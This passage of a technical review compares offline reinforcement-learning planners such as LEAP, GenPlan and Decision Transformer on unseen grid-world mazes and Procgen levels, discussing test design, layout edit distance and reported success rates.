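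Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues list the skills that each level requires, which helps to find pairs of levels that differ by only one skill. GoToObj, a room with one object, requires only room navigation, and GoToObjMaze adds only maze navigation. GoTo likewise adds only maze navigation to GoToLocal. Going from GoToLocal to GoToObjMaze, however, adds maze navigation but also removes other difficulties, since the agent no longer has to ignore distractors or understand which object the instruction means.

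Mazes with similar names can have different layouts in different papers. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *GenPlan*, list four obstacles for their single-goal S4 maze and seven for their S7 maze, whereas Chen and colleagues list one obstacle for each maze. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Chen and colleagues also built three easy-to-hard tests of their own. In the easy one, LEAP trained in an empty 8-by-8 room and was tested with 14 obstacles, so only the number of objects changed. In the other two, it trained in a single room and was tested in either a four-room maze on a 7-by-7 grid or a nine-room maze on a 10-by-10 grid. By the formula above, both mazes have rooms of size 4, so they differ mainly in the number of rooms. Each maze differs from the single training room in several ways.

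### Keeping the input the same

The actions and the type of goal should normally stay fixed. The observation is harder to keep fixed because a picture of the whole layout grows with the grid. In the Farama Foundation's *optimal fullobs v0* dataset for a BabyAI maze, each observation covers 22 by 22 tiles, compared with 7 by 7 for the usual partial view. A network built for an 8-by-8 picture may not accept a 22-by-22 one. The designer can pad small rooms with blank tiles so that every picture is the same size, but then walls and objects appear during the test in places that were always blank in training.

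Coordinates cause a similar problem. LEAP receives the agent's position and direction and, where available, the position of the goal. Coordinates run from 1 to 6 in an 8-by-8 room and from 1 to 17 in a 19-by-19 maze, so an agent trained in the room could fail in the maze because it has never received a number as large as 15. The partial view avoids both problems, but it requires the agent to remember where it has been.

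The designer also decides what help the agent gets during the test, such as the goal's coordinates, a written instruction, a map or a target return. Karthikeyan and Pant tested LEAP with and without the coordinates. In 19-by-19 mazes with one goal, its success rate was 33 percent with them and 12 percent without. LEAP had trained on mazes of this kind, so unfamiliar layouts don't explain the difference. An agent with the coordinates has to plan a route, while an agent without them must first find the goal. Comparing their success rates is therefore weak evidence of which agent handles new mazes better.

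### Layout edit distance

Some unseen layouts are almost identical to a training layout, and others are very different. Sobal and colleagues measured this with layout edit distance: the smallest number of cells that one would have to change, from wall to open or from open to wall, to turn the test layout into its nearest training layout. In symbols,

$$D_{\min} = \min_i\, d\left(L_{\text{test}}, L_{\text{train}}^{(i)}\right),$$

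where $d$ counts the cells in which two grids differ. Here is an example with two training layouts:

```
Training 1   Training 2   Test
....         ....         ....
.##.         .#.#         .##.
.##.         .#..         .#..
....         .##.         .#..
```

The test layout differs from Training 1 in two cells, one in the third row and one in the fourth. It differs from Training 2 in three cells, two in the second row and one in the fourth. Its edit distance is 2, the smaller of these two counts.

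Sobal and colleagues trained agents on five layouts, grouped new layouts by their edit distance from the training layouts, and ran 25 trials per group. Most agents did worse as the distance grew. The researchers call the more distant layouts out-of-distribution, but the same generator produced the training layouts, so in the stricter sense the distant ones are only unseen. A larger training sample would reduce the edit distance to many of the same test layouts.

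It is also a poor measure of difficulty. Suppose the agent has to go from S to G in Training 1:

```
Training 1   Distance 1   Distance 2
S...         S...         S...
.##.         ###.         .###
.##.         .##.         .###
G...         G...         G...
```

One new wall in the middle layout blocks the direct path and lengthens the route from 3 moves to 9. The right-hand layout has two new walls, but the route is still 3 moves. Edit distance ignores the positions of the start and the goal, and it can't compare grids of different sizes. It also treats mirror images as different. A mirrored copy of Training 2 differs from the original in six cells, although all its routes have the same lengths. A designer who groups test layouts by edit distance should therefore also report the shortest route for each group.

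### Held-out combinations

A test can be unfamiliar without being harder. Suppose the training data include yellow keys and green boxes but no yellow boxes, and the test asks the agent to go to a yellow box. The room is no larger than in training, and the agent has no farther to travel. If it fails, it probably hasn't learned to treat colour and shape as separate properties. By contrast, an agent in a larger maze may recognise a familiar goal but fail to reach it.

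*Is Feedback All You Need?* (McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2023) held out three such combinations in eight BabyAI levels: yellow boxes as goals, blue balls as the object to put something next to, and starting positions in the top left of a room. It also held out two values altogether: goals that the instruction places "on your right", and rooms smaller than 8 by 8 tiles. The room-size test goes from harder to easier, since smaller rooms are quicker to cross. Each out-of-distribution test set differed from training in exactly one of these ways. A control set used new random seeds but none of the held-out combinations or values.

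The experiment compared versions of Decision Transformer that received different signals. One signal was written feedback, such as a note that a wall blocks the way or that the agent has completed part of the task. All the training data came from a random policy. The score was the average share of subgoals completed, so an agent could earn credit for reaching a ball even if it failed to pick it up.

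Replacing the return-to-go with feedback made almost no difference on the control set (0.05 percentage points) but raised the average out-of-distribution score by 2.3 points. The gain was largest for goals in the held-out direction. But when the agent already had the instruction, adding only the sentences about completed subgoals lowered the control score by 1.3 points and the out-of-distribution score by 2.2. These differences are small and come from a single family of agents, but comparing them with the control set shows that two agents can perform about equally in familiar kinds of rooms and differently in unfamiliar ones.

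### A complete protocol

The following design for a BabyAI-style world puts these choices together. Its numbers are illustrative.

The training generator makes four-room layouts with rooms of size 5, which gives a 9-by-9 grid. Half the doors are closed, so the data include the action that opens them. The shortest route to the goal takes 4 to 10 steps. Each layout contains the goal and one other object because, as Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues point out for GoToObj, an agent in a room with only one object can succeed without understanding the instruction. An agent that ignored the instruction would fail as soon as distractors appeared, however well it could navigate.

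The researcher generates 2,000 layouts and records the BabyAI bot playing five episodes in each. A tenth of the bot's actions are random, and it continues from wherever they leave it. The agent always receives a 7-by-7 view and a written instruction, but not the goal's coordinates.

The test sets form a ladder in which each rung changes one property:

| Test set | Rooms | Shortest route | Distractors | Change from the row above |
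|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4 | 4–10 steps | 1 | – |
| Rung 1 | 4 | 11–16 steps | 1 | Longer routes |
| Rung 2 | 9 | 11–16 steps | 1 | More rooms |
| Rung 3 | 9 | 17–30 steps | 1 | Longer routes |
| Rung 4 | 9 | 17–30 steps | 6 | More distractors |

Rung 2 needs a larger grid, 13 by 13, but its routes are no longer than those in rung 1, so the extra rooms mainly add wrong turns. Rung 4 uses the same mazes, starts and goals as rung 3 and adds five objects that don't block the way. The researcher can therefore compare results on these two rungs maze by maze.

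Each difficulty level has 250 layouts, the number of test environments that Karthikeyan and Pant used. With a success rate near 50 percent, the standard error for one trained agent is about 3 percentage points. With 25 layouts it would be 10 points, too large to distinguish neighbouring levels reliably. The researcher tests every agent on the same layouts and repeats the training several times with different random seeds.

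The control set contains new layouts from the training generator. A high score on it shows that the agent learned the task and didn't just memorise its training layouts. If the control score is low, the harder tests can't reveal much about larger mazes. Sobal and colleagues added an even simpler check by training and testing every method on one fixed maze. All of them reached 100 percent, so failures elsewhere are unlikely to be due to a faulty implementation or an inability to steer.

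A second group of agents trains on layouts like those in each rung, using data recorded in the same way but excluding the test layouts. Their scores serve as a ceiling for the original agent. Suppose the original agent succeeds in 92 percent of episodes on rung 1 and 60 percent on rung 2. If an agent trained on nine-room mazes scores 62 percent on rung 2, the mazes are hard for this type of agent even after practice on similar ones. If it scores 93 percent, the network can handle such mazes, and most of the original agent's drop comes from not having trained on them.

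The ceiling is a reference point rather than a strict limit, because an agent trained on too little maze data can do worse than one trained on plenty of data from easier rooms. Maze recordings are longer, so the researcher should train two ceiling agents, one on as many episodes as the easy-room agent and one on as many steps.

The researcher uses a separate validation set of 100 layouts to choose settings such as Decision Transformer's target return or the strength of CQL's pessimism. This prevents a high score that comes from trying many settings on the test layouts and keeping the best. The validation layouts should come from the training generator, because choosing settings on nine-room mazes would give the agent indirect help with the test. Researchers may be tempted to do so anyway, since the best settings can differ between easy and hard layouts. Karthikeyan and Pant, for instance,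 required more randomness in GenPlan's actions for tests in harder environments (a minimum entropy of 0.7) than for tests in the kind of environment it had trained in (0.3). A researcher who wants to tune for hard mazes can set aside extra mazes for this, but should then report that the test is no longer fully zero-shot. Even validation on easy layouts lets the agent act in the simulator before the final test, which real applications may not allow.

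The researcher also reports the step limit and a random agent's score for each difficulty level, because both affect how to interpret the success rate.

The order in which the test adds difficulties can affect the result. Distractors might do little harm in a maze with four rooms and a lot in one with nine, where the agent has more to remember, but this design only tests them with nine. Another test set with four rooms, short routes and six distractors would show whether the effect of distractors depends on the size of the maze.

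## What happened when planners trained in single rooms were put in mazes?

Two studies trained sequence-model agents in single rooms and tested them in mazes. Chen and colleagues (2023) tested LEAP, and Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) tested GenPlan. In a nine-room maze with one goal, both agents did about as well after training in single rooms as after training in mazes, while Decision Transformer's success rate roughly halved. Mazes with two goals or closed doors were much harder. Karthikeyan and Pant gave only some agents the goal's position, which makes their main result harder to interpret.

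### How LEAP scores and revises a plan

Unlike Decision Transformer, LEAP drafts a block of $T$ actions and can change any of them before it moves. Its network is a masked language model: during training, it sees a recorded trajectory with one action hidden and predicts that action from those before and after it. The loss is

$$L_{MLM}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,t}\left[-\log p_\theta(a_t \mid \tau_{ctx}, a_{-t})\right],$$

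where $a_{-t}$ stands for all the actions except $a_t$, and $\tau_{ctx}$ is the context, which in most of the BabyAI tests is just the current state. The loss doesn't include reward, so LEAP depends on good recordings, as behaviour cloning does.

The same network can score a complete plan. Chen and colleagues call the score the energy:

$$E_\theta(\tau) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid \tau_{ctx}, a_{-t}).$$

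A plan has low energy if the network assigns each action a high probability given all the others. LEAP starts its search for such a plan with $T$ blanks. At each iteration it blanks out one or more actions and draws replacements from the network's probabilities, which is called Gibbs sampling. After the last iteration, the agent carries out all $T$ actions and then plans again.

Here is one such step in a small room. The agent starts at A, facing up, and plans three actions:

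```
#####
#...#
#G..#
#.A.#
#####
```

Only "forward, turn left, forward" reaches the goal in three actions. Suppose the current draft is "forward, forward, forward". The probabilities below are invented, and each one depends on the other two actions in the plan:

| Plan | First action | Second action | Third action | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward, forward, forward | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.51 |
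| forward, turn left, forward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

LEAP blanks out the second action. Given the forward moves on either side, the network assigns "turn left" a probability of 0.9 and "forward" 0.1. If LEAP draws the left turn, the first and third actions stay the same but become more likely because they now fit the rest of the plan, and the energy falls from 3.51 to 0.32. If it draws "forward" again, it needs a later iteration to fix the plan.

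While LEAP plans, it fills every future state in its input with a copy of the current one instead of predicting where the agent will be after each action. The network must therefore infer from the actions alone that the agent will be one tile above A when it turns.

### Why more sampling might be enough

Chen and colleagues argue that judging a plan can stay simple even when finding one gets harder. The energy function may only need to detect faults such as walking into an obstacle, which look the same in a room and in a maze. But the number of possible plans grows quickly with length. With three movement actions, there are 243 plans of five actions and about 14 million plans of fifteen. If the energy function still works in the maze, LEAP can compensate by running more sampling iterations. It used 10 iterations to plan five actions in the single rooms and 50 to plan fifteen in the 19-by-19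 maze.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the energy function still works. Energy measures how closely a plan resembles the recordings, not whether it reaches the goal. If someone put a wall on the tile above A and the network failed to detect it, the second plan in the table would keep its energy of 0.32, and longer sampling would only make LEAP more likely to choose it. In a maze, the right move may also lead away from the goal, towards a doorway, and recordings from a single room contain few examples of such moves.

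An experiment with different search methods supports both the argument and this objection. When the masked model scored the plans, choosing the best of 30 random plans gave a success rate of 23.3 percent. Repeatedly keeping the best three plans and altering them gave 57.5 percent, and Gibbs sampling gave 62.5 percent. Chen and colleagues then replaced the masked model with a network they had trained to output an energy for a whole trajectory directly. The same three methods now gave 25.0, 12.5 and 15.5 percent. The two more thorough searches did worse than choosing among random plans, which shows that better search helps only if the model scoring the plans is good.

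More iterations also raised LEAP's success rate in a 7-by-7 room with five obstacles. But LEAP had trained on that level, so this result does not show whether more iterations help on new levels.

### LEAP's main results come from familiar levels

The best-known LEAP scores compare it with several other offline agents on BabyAI levels. One of these is MOPO, which learns a model of how the world responds to actions and uses it to train a policy. The success rates on the four navigation levels, in percent, are:

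| Level | LEAP | MOPO | IQL | Decision Transformer | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocalS7N5 | 91.0 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| GoToLocalS8N7 | 95.0 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.5 | 61.5 |
| GoToObjMazeS4 | 62.5 | 60.0 | 52.5 | 46.5 | 24.0 |
| GoToObjMazeS7 | 42.5 | 30.5 | 29.0 | 22.0 | 18.0 |

Chen and colleagues tested each agent on the level that had supplied its 500 demonstrations, so these tests don't measure how well agents transfer from easy levels to hard ones. LEAP's fall from 95.0 to 42.5 percent shows only that large mazes are harder to learn.

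The comparison is fair at least in what the agents could see, since they all received a picture of the whole grid, the instruction and the same coordinates as LEAP. LEAP leads MOPO by 12 points in the largest maze but by only 2.5 in the smaller one. A second table in the same paper gives LEAP 65.0 and 45.5 percent in these two mazes, also with optimal data, so a gap of two or three points means little.

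LEAP's advantage over Decision Transformer in the largest maze shrank from about 20 points to 5 when a fifth of all turns failed at random, in both training and testing. Under those conditions, LEAP scored 33.3 percent and Decision Transformer 28.3 percent.

### LEAP's tests in unfamiliar layouts

Chen and colleagues' three easy-to-hard tests compared LEAP with only two other agents:

| Training | Test | LEAP | IQL | Decision Transformer |
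|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty 8×8 room | Same size, 14 obstacles | 77.5% | 60.5% | 36.0% |
| Single room | Four-room maze, 7×7 | 64.0% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Single room | Nine-room maze, 10×10 | 61.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% |

LEAP had the highest average score, 67.5 percent, compared with 61.2 for IQL and 32.7 for Decision Transformer. But IQL scored highest in the largest maze without searching at test time, which is evidence against search being the main reason for LEAP's success in the mazes. IQL also scored higher with nine rooms than with four, so the "hard" test wasn't harder for every agent.

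The results don't divide neatly into sequence models and value-based agents either. LEAP and Decision Transformer are both sequence models, but on average LEAP came first and Decision Transformer came last. Chen and colleagues built IQL's networks from the same kind of transformer as LEAP's, so the type of network doesn't explain the difference between LEAP and IQL.

In a related experiment, researchers placed deadly lava tiles in the agents' way. LEAP's network had not been trained on lava, so they added a second energy term that heavily penalized any immediate step into lava. They blocked the same steps for the other agents. With up to two lava tiles in an 8-by-8 room, LEAP succeeded in 92.0 percent of episodes and IQL in 90.5 percent. With up to five, LEAP succeeded in 64.5 percent, IQL in 52.0 percent and Decision Transformer in 20.0 percent. Being able to add a rule without retraining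 is useful, but someone has to know the rule and where it applies.

LEAP can also combine two networks by adding their energies. One network had learned to find routes in 10-by-10 mazes and another to pick up objects in a single room. Together they picked up objects in the maze 43.0 percent of the time, compared with 15.5 percent for Decision Transformer and 11.5 percent for IQL. This recombines two skills, since one of the networks had already been trained in mazes.

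### How GenPlan fills in a plan

GenPlan predicts goals and future states as well as actions. It uses a discrete flow model, which learns to turn a corrupted sequence into a clean one. During training, the program picks a random number $t$ between 0 and 1. Each item in a recorded trajectory keeps its value with probability $t$ and becomes a blank with probability $1-t$. The network then learns to restore the blanks. For a sequence $x$ of actions, states or goals, the loss is

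$$L_x = -\sum_{k\,:\,x_k^t\ \text{blank}} \log p_\theta(x_k^1 \mid \tau^t, o),$$

where $x_k^1$ is the true value, $\tau^t$ is the corrupted trajectory and $o$ is what the agent observes: a picture of the grid, the instruction and its own position. The total adds up the losses for actions, states and goals.

To plan, GenPlan begins with blanks only and moves $t$ from 0 to 1 in steps of $\Delta t$. With the standard schedule in the paper, each remaining blank gets a value with probability

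$$\frac{\Delta t}{1-t}.$$

For a plan of ten actions and five steps, these probabilities are 0.2, 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and 1, so each step fills two actions on average. In an example from Karthikeyan and Pant, the steps fill three actions, then one, then one, then the remaining five. Once this version fills a blank, it doesn't change that value again, whereas LEAP can redraw the same action many times. A second version of GenPlan starts from random values instead of blanks.

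Predicting the states is meant to stop the agent from stalling. When the goal is far away, the agent may not be able to work out its next move from the goal's position alone, but it can from a predicted position on the next tile.

GenPlan also has a lower limit on how random its actions may be. Training minimises the loss subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathcal{H}\left(p_\theta(a_k \mid a^0, o)\right)\right] \geq \beta,$$

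where $a^0$ is the fully corrupted action sequence and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, which is zero for a certain choice and 0.69 for an even choice between two actions. Read literally, a limit of $\beta = 0.7$ requires about one such coin flip per plan. The idea is to leave some probability for actions that the recordings don't contain, such as opening a door. It can also get the agent out of a loop. Karthikeyan and Pant report that LEAP often kept walking forward or turning on the spot, since these actions are common in demonstrations and so have low energy.

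### GenPlan's results in harder layouts

Karthikeyan and Pant trained the agents to reach a single goal in rooms without inner walls. They then tested them on five harder levels, with 250 new environments for each. The table gives success rates in percent. "GenPlan" is the version that starts with blanks, and "told" means that the agent received the goal's position from the simulator:

| Test level | GenPlan | GenPlan, random start | LEAP, told | LEAP, not told | Decision Transformer, told |
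|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 room, two goals | 88.0 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 25.6 |
| Nine-room maze, one goal | 62.0 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 44.8 | 24.0 |
| Nine-room maze, closed doors | 34.8 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| Nine-room maze, two goals | 34.8 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 14.0 | 3.6 |
| Four rooms, goals in order, blocked paths | 42.0 | 35.6 | 38.0 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Average | 52.3 | 46.8 | 38.5 | 34.8 | 18.2 |

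The first level's name, LocS10N10G2, implies one room with ten obstacles. The paper's list of settings gives it ten rooms and four obstacles, which is probably a mistake.

The paper claims an improvement of "over 10%", measured in percentage points. GenPlan's average success rate was 52.3%, against 38.5% for the best competitor, which is a lead of 13.8 points, or 36% in relative terms. The average is correct, but the lead varies from 24.8 points on the closed-door level to 4 points on the last level, a lead too small to be reliable with 250 episodes. Without the closed-door level, the average lead would be 11.1 points. The version of GenPlan with a random start leads LEAP by only 8.3 points on average and loses to it on the last level.

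The closed-door result is the most surprising, because no agent opens a door in the training data. LEAP and Decision Transformer succeeded in at most a tenth of the episodes. GenPlan succeeded more often, probably because its forced randomness occasionally produces the "open" action in front of a door. Episodes could last up to 499 steps on a 10-by-10 grid, which leaves time for many attempts.

Karthikeyan and Pant removed parts of GenPlan one at a time to see which ones matter. On the four-room level, success fell from 42.0 to 32.8 percent without the joint prediction of states and goals, and to 34.8 percent without the entropy limit. Either change puts GenPlan below LEAP's 38.0 percent on that level. They also gave LEAP an entropy limit, in the version without the goal's position. Its average rose only from 34.8 to 37.9 percent, so randomness alone doesn't account for GenPlan's lead.

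When the researchers removed the instruction, GenPlan's success rate on the first level fell from 88 to 73 percent, which suggests that this level doesn't test much understanding. An agent that isn't told which objects to visit can apparently reach them anyway, either because it can infer them from the picture or because it comes across them by chance within the 299 steps allowed.

### Who knew where the goal was

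LEAP and Decision Transformer received the positions of the final goal and any intermediate goals from the simulator, while GenPlan had to infer them from the picture and the instruction. Karthikeyan and Pant explain that they supplied the positions to make the first two agents more competitive, because those agents were bad at predicting goals and often placed them in the corners of the grid.

GenPlan's disadvantage is smaller than it sounds because its input shows the whole grid, including every room and object. It has to recognise the right object in the picture, but it doesn't have to explore to find it. This makes its task much easier than that of a robot entering an unknown building.

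GenPlan leads LEAP by 13.8 points, but LEAP is given the position and GenPlan is not. If the position helps, this figure understates GenPlan's advantage. The lead is 17.5 points over LEAP without the position, and 14.4 points when that version also has an entropy limit. The last comparison is the fairest of the three because neither agent is given the position and both have to act somewhat randomly.

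However, knowing the goal's position helped LEAP much less in unfamiliar mazes than in familiar ones. After training in mazes, LEAP averaged 31.0 percent with the position and 19.9 without it. After training in rooms, it averaged 38.5 percent with the position and 34.8 without it on the five harder levels, and with closed doors the position made no difference. One likely reason is that in an empty room an agent can reach the goal by turning towards it and walking. An agent that has learned this rule will walk into walls in a maze, even if it knows where the goal is.

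We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether GenPlan is better at planning routes or just better at reading goals from pictures. Giving GenPlan the true position as well would help separate these explanations. Decision Transformer's failures are easier to interpret because it was given the goal's position and still reached both goals in only 3.6 percent of the two-goal mazes.

The agents also differed in how long they could search. Karthikeyan and Pant gave LEAP 10 iterations for ten-action plans in the nine-room mazes, whereas Chen and colleagues had used 30 for plans of the same length. If each iteration redraws one action at random, 35 percent of the actions are never redrawn in 10 iterations, compared with 4 percent in 30. This matters because the argument for LEAP is that harder layouts need more sampling. LEAP came closest to GenPlan on the four-room level, where it had 40 iterations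 for 20 actions, twice as many per action as in the nine-room mazes. One level is weak evidence that more iterations would help. A rerun would be easy to do but slow, since 250 test episodes in the smaller mazes took LEAP 10 minutes, compared with 3 for GenPlan.

How often the agents replan may matter even more. In another test, a fifth of the turns went wrong at random and every agent made a new plan after each step. In the nine-room maze with one goal, GenPlan scored 54.8 percent and LEAP 52.0. The gap had been 14 points when the agents carried out whole plans and no turns went wrong at random. New plans and random turns can both break a loop, so part of GenPlan's usual lead may come from LEAP getting stuck in loops.

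### The same mazes after different training

Both studies also scored agents that had trained in nine-room mazes, and their scores give a reference point for the room-trained agents. These are the success rates in 10-by-10 mazes with one goal, in percent:

| Agent | 2023, trained in mazes | 2023, trained in rooms | 2025, trained in mazes | 2025, trained in rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 46.5 | 24.5 | 46.8 | 24.0 |
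| LEAP, told the goal's position | 62.5 | 61.0 | 49.2 | 48.0 |
| LEAP, not told | – | – | 44.0 | 44.8 |
| IQL | 52.5 | 65.5 | – | – |
| GenPlan | – | – | 62.0 | 62.0 |

In both studies, Decision Transformer lost about half its success when it trained in single rooms instead of mazes, and LEAP lost almost nothing. Something other than single-room training must therefore explain LEAP's lower scores in 2025, such as the shorter search or the larger number of obstacles. GenPlan lost nothing either, so it already had its advantage over LEAP in this maze when both trained in mazes.

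The comparison isn't exact. In the 2025 study, the room-trained agents had 499 steps and the maze-trained agents 399, and GenPlan used a higher entropy limit after training in rooms. The 2023 test used a customised maze that may differ in its objects. These differences could explain the surprising result that IQL did 13 points better without training in mazes. Another possible explanation is that IQL learns more from 500 demonstrations in a simple room than from 500 in a maze.

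The picture changes when the maze has two goals or closed doors. These scores all come from Karthikeyan and Pant:

| Agent | Two goals, trained in mazes | Two goals, trained in rooms | Closed doors, trained in mazes | Closed doors, trained in rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPlan | 39.6 | 34.8 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| LEAP, told | 37.6 | 18.4 | 38.8 | 10.0 |
| Decision Transformer, told | 35.2 | 3.6 | 40.0 | 8.8 |

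With two goals, the three agents score within 5 points of each other after training in mazes, but 31 points apart after training in rooms. This is better evidence of GenPlan's ability to adapt than its average lead, because it shows that the other two agents can handle these mazes after training in similar ones.

Success in familiar mazes is a poor predictor of success in unfamiliar ones. In the 19-by-19 maze with one goal, where every agent had trained in mazes, Decision Transformer scored 40.0 percent and LEAP scored 33.2 percent. The 2023 study found the opposite order, with LEAP at 42.5 percent and Decision Transformer at 22.0 percent. How well researchers set up a competing agent can evidently affect its score as much as the method does.

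### Adaptformer and later work

*Adaptformer* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2024), a predecessor of GenPlan, combined LEAP's energy function with predicted intermediate goals and an entropy limit. It learned from demonstrations with one goal, but when tested with two goals in nine-room mazes it succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for LEAP. The reported spreads were wide, at 16 and 29 points. The later GenPlan scored only 39.6 percent on a level with the same name, so it isn't clear that the newer method is better.

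In the most extreme test in the Adaptformer paper, the agents were trained on a single recorded random walk of 100 steps that never opened a door. They then had to cross two rooms with a door between them. Adaptformer succeeded in 71 percent of the runs, while LEAP got stuck in a loop and failed in all 150. One random walk can hardly teach an agent to navigate, so Adaptformer's score is probably due mostly to persistent, varied attempts. Adaptformer was also run on a small wheeled robot, at 30 centimetres per tile, but as a demonstration rather than a measured test.

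GenPlan's advantage was much smaller outside grid worlds. Karthikeyan and Pant trained it on five tasks for a simulated robot arm and tested it on four new ones, with GenPlan planning one action at a time. It succeeded in 33 percent of attempts on the new tasks, compared with 30 percent for a version of Decision Transformer. On the five training tasks, GenPlan succeeded in 79 percent of attempts and the Decision Transformer version in 88 percent.

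Several papers from 2026 address parts of the same question but don't repeat the room-to-maze tests. *GenPlanner* (2026), which is unrelated to GenPlan, gave three networks a map with the start and goal marked and asked for a route. The two that refined the route in steps beat the one that drew it in one pass, and their advantage was greater in larger mazes. This supports the case for revising plans, at least when the agent has a complete map.

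Revising plans can take a lot of computation, however. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, planners that search with a learned world model beat value-based agents in new mazes. A planner that first chose intermediate targets did better than one that searched directly for actions, and used a quarter of the computation. More sampling may be enough in principle, but dividing up the search better can greatly reduce the amount needed.

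*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes another method called LEAP, unrelated to the 2023 one. It kept an existing world model fixed and changed the planner and the way it reads the final state. Average success on four tasks rose from 77.5 to 94.8 percent. On one of these tasks, getting from one room to another, success rose from 85 to 100 percent.

*Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) provides the fairest comparison of two planners. It tested two ways of generating plans on MiniGrid tasks, with the same training data, network design, goal or return information, test environments and replanning frequency. One planner reached the goal faster in an empty room, while the other earned more reward in a task with a locked door.

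## Which offline agents cope best with unseen layouts?

The two room-to-maze studies did not test behaviour cloning, the simplest of the agents, on harder layouts. Other researchers have compared cloning with sequence-model and value-based agents, mostly on new layouts from the same generator as the training layouts, and no type of agent did best in every comparison. Cloning did best in a set of video games and roughly tied with CQL in a small grid world. In random mazes, both cloning and value-based agents failed, and only an agent that planned with a learned model of movement kept reaching the goal.

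### Behaviour cloning leads on Procgen

Mediratta and colleagues compared six offline agents on the 16 Procgen games. For each game, they trained an online agent with PPO for 25 million steps on 200 levels. They then recorded a million steps of its play on the same levels and trained the offline agents on the recordings. The six were behaviour cloning, Decision Transformer, BCQ, CQL, IQL and a transformer version of behaviour cloning, which receives recent states and actions like Decision Transformer but no return-to-go. Each agent then played 100 episodes on new levels, and the scores are averages over five training runs.

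Behavioral cloning had the highest score on new levels in 12 of the 16 games, and it beat Decision Transformer in all 16. Value-based agents came first in the other four: Bigfish, Bossfight, Fruitbot and Starpilot. In those games the agent mostly dodges, shoots or collects things, and finding a route matters little.

Cloning has an advantage when every recording comes from an expert, so Mediratta and colleagues made a second dataset, half from the expert and half from an earlier version of it that scored half as much. Cloning still came first in nine games, value-based agents came first in the same four as before, and the two transformers came first in three between them. The mixed data should have helped value-based agents, because they can learn to choose the better actions while cloning copies good and bad alike.

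One of those three was Maze, the game most like a navigation test. A mouse earns 10 points if it reaches a piece of cheese and nothing otherwise, so the average scores convert directly into success rates, in percent:

| Agent | Expert data, training levels | Expert data, new levels | Mixed data, training levels | Mixed data, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 90 | 45 | 78 | 48 |
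| Transformer cloning | 81 | 43 | 58 | 48 |
| Decision Transformer | 87 | 39 | 59 | 55 |
| BCQ | 78 | 25 | 47 | 19 |
| CQL | 73 | 30 | 38 | 20 |
| IQL | 75 | 27 | 45 | 21 |

When trained on expert data, every agent loses between 38 and 53 points on new levels. The value-based agents finish last partly because they already scored lower than the others on the training levels.

Decision Transformer had the best result on new mazes, scoring 55 percent with mixed data, up from 39 percent with expert data. The weaker player probably took more wrong turns and recovered from some, which would give the agent examples of what to do away from the best route. But the mixed-data scores come from only three training runs, and cloning gained just three points from the same change in data.

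Heist, a game in which the agent needs coloured keys to get past locks, was much harder. With expert data, cloning fell from 78 percent on training levels to 24 percent on new ones, Decision Transformer from 73 to 18, and IQL from 50 to 6.

The scores in Miner, where the agent digs through earth for diamonds, help to explain Decision Transformer's poor showing. Ordinary cloning scored 12.4 on training levels and 7.9 on new ones. Transformer cloning scored 11.1 and 1.5, and Decision Transformer 11.4 and 1.5. Both transformers learned the training levels well but could do almost nothing on new ones. Transformer cloning never received a return-to-go, so the return can't be the main cause. Using several recent steps as input may make it easier for a network to identify a level and reproduce the solution it learned in training.

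The return-to-go may have had little effect anyway. During tuning, Mediratta and colleagues tried the highest return in the training data and five times that as target returns. The best settings used the larger target, so the Maze agent's target was about 50 points in a game that awards 10.

On average, all six agents did worse on new levels than the PPO agent that produced their data. PPO had learned from 25 times as many steps, which it had collected itself.

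### The ranking changes on a single level

Mediratta and colleagues also trained and tested the agents on one level at a time. With expert data, most agents matched PPO in most games, and several reached the maximum score in Maze. With mixed data, the value-based agents generally matched or beat cloning. On one of the two levels, they did so in nine of the 16 games and were clearly ahead in several, including Heist and Jumper.

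This fits earlier work on single environments, so faulty code is an unlikely explanation for the results on 200 levels. It also means that a ranking from the standard maze benchmarks, where agents train and test on the same walls, is a poor guide to which agent will do best on new layouts.

### Two student projects in four rooms

Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology repeated parts of this comparison in a MiniGrid world of four rooms. Both were small and used little computing power, so they are weaker evidence than the Procgen study, but their layouts are much closer to those in room-to-maze tests.

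In *Multi-task Offline Reinforcement Learning with CQL*, Lipinskas (2024) compared CQL with behaviour cloning on a 9-by-9 grid. Each of the four inner walls has a door in one of three places, which gives $3^4 = 81$ wall layouts. The agents trained on 40 tasks with different layouts and could see the whole grid. They received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 100 steps. Lipinskas tested them on 40 tasks with wall layouts from training and 40 with new layouts.

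CQL and cloning performed about equally on new walls, whether the data came from an expert, from a mixture of expert and weaker actions, or from random walks followed by the shortest route to the goal. CQL took a small lead with 10,000 steps of the mixed data, but that lead disappeared with 100,000 steps. It also led slightly towards the end of training on 100,000 steps of the random-walk data. Lipinskas suggests that CQL learned to pick out the good final part of each random-walk recording, while cloning also imitated the random part.

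CQL's penalty is a form of the cloning loss, which makes the tie less surprising. The new layouts also closely resembled the training layouts. If the 40 training layouts were chosen at random from the 81, a new layout has over a 99 percent chance of differing from at least one of them by a single door. An agent could score well by treating each new layout as a slightly altered old one.

*Performance of Decision Transformer in multi-task offline reinforcement learning* (Bieszczad, 2024) tested Decision Transformer in the same kind of world with a limit of 20 steps. With expert data, behavioral cloning did better on the training tasks but Decision Transformer did better on new ones, the opposite of the Procgen result. But Decision Transformer didn't consistently solve more than 60 percent of new tasks, and it took about ten times as long to train as cloning.

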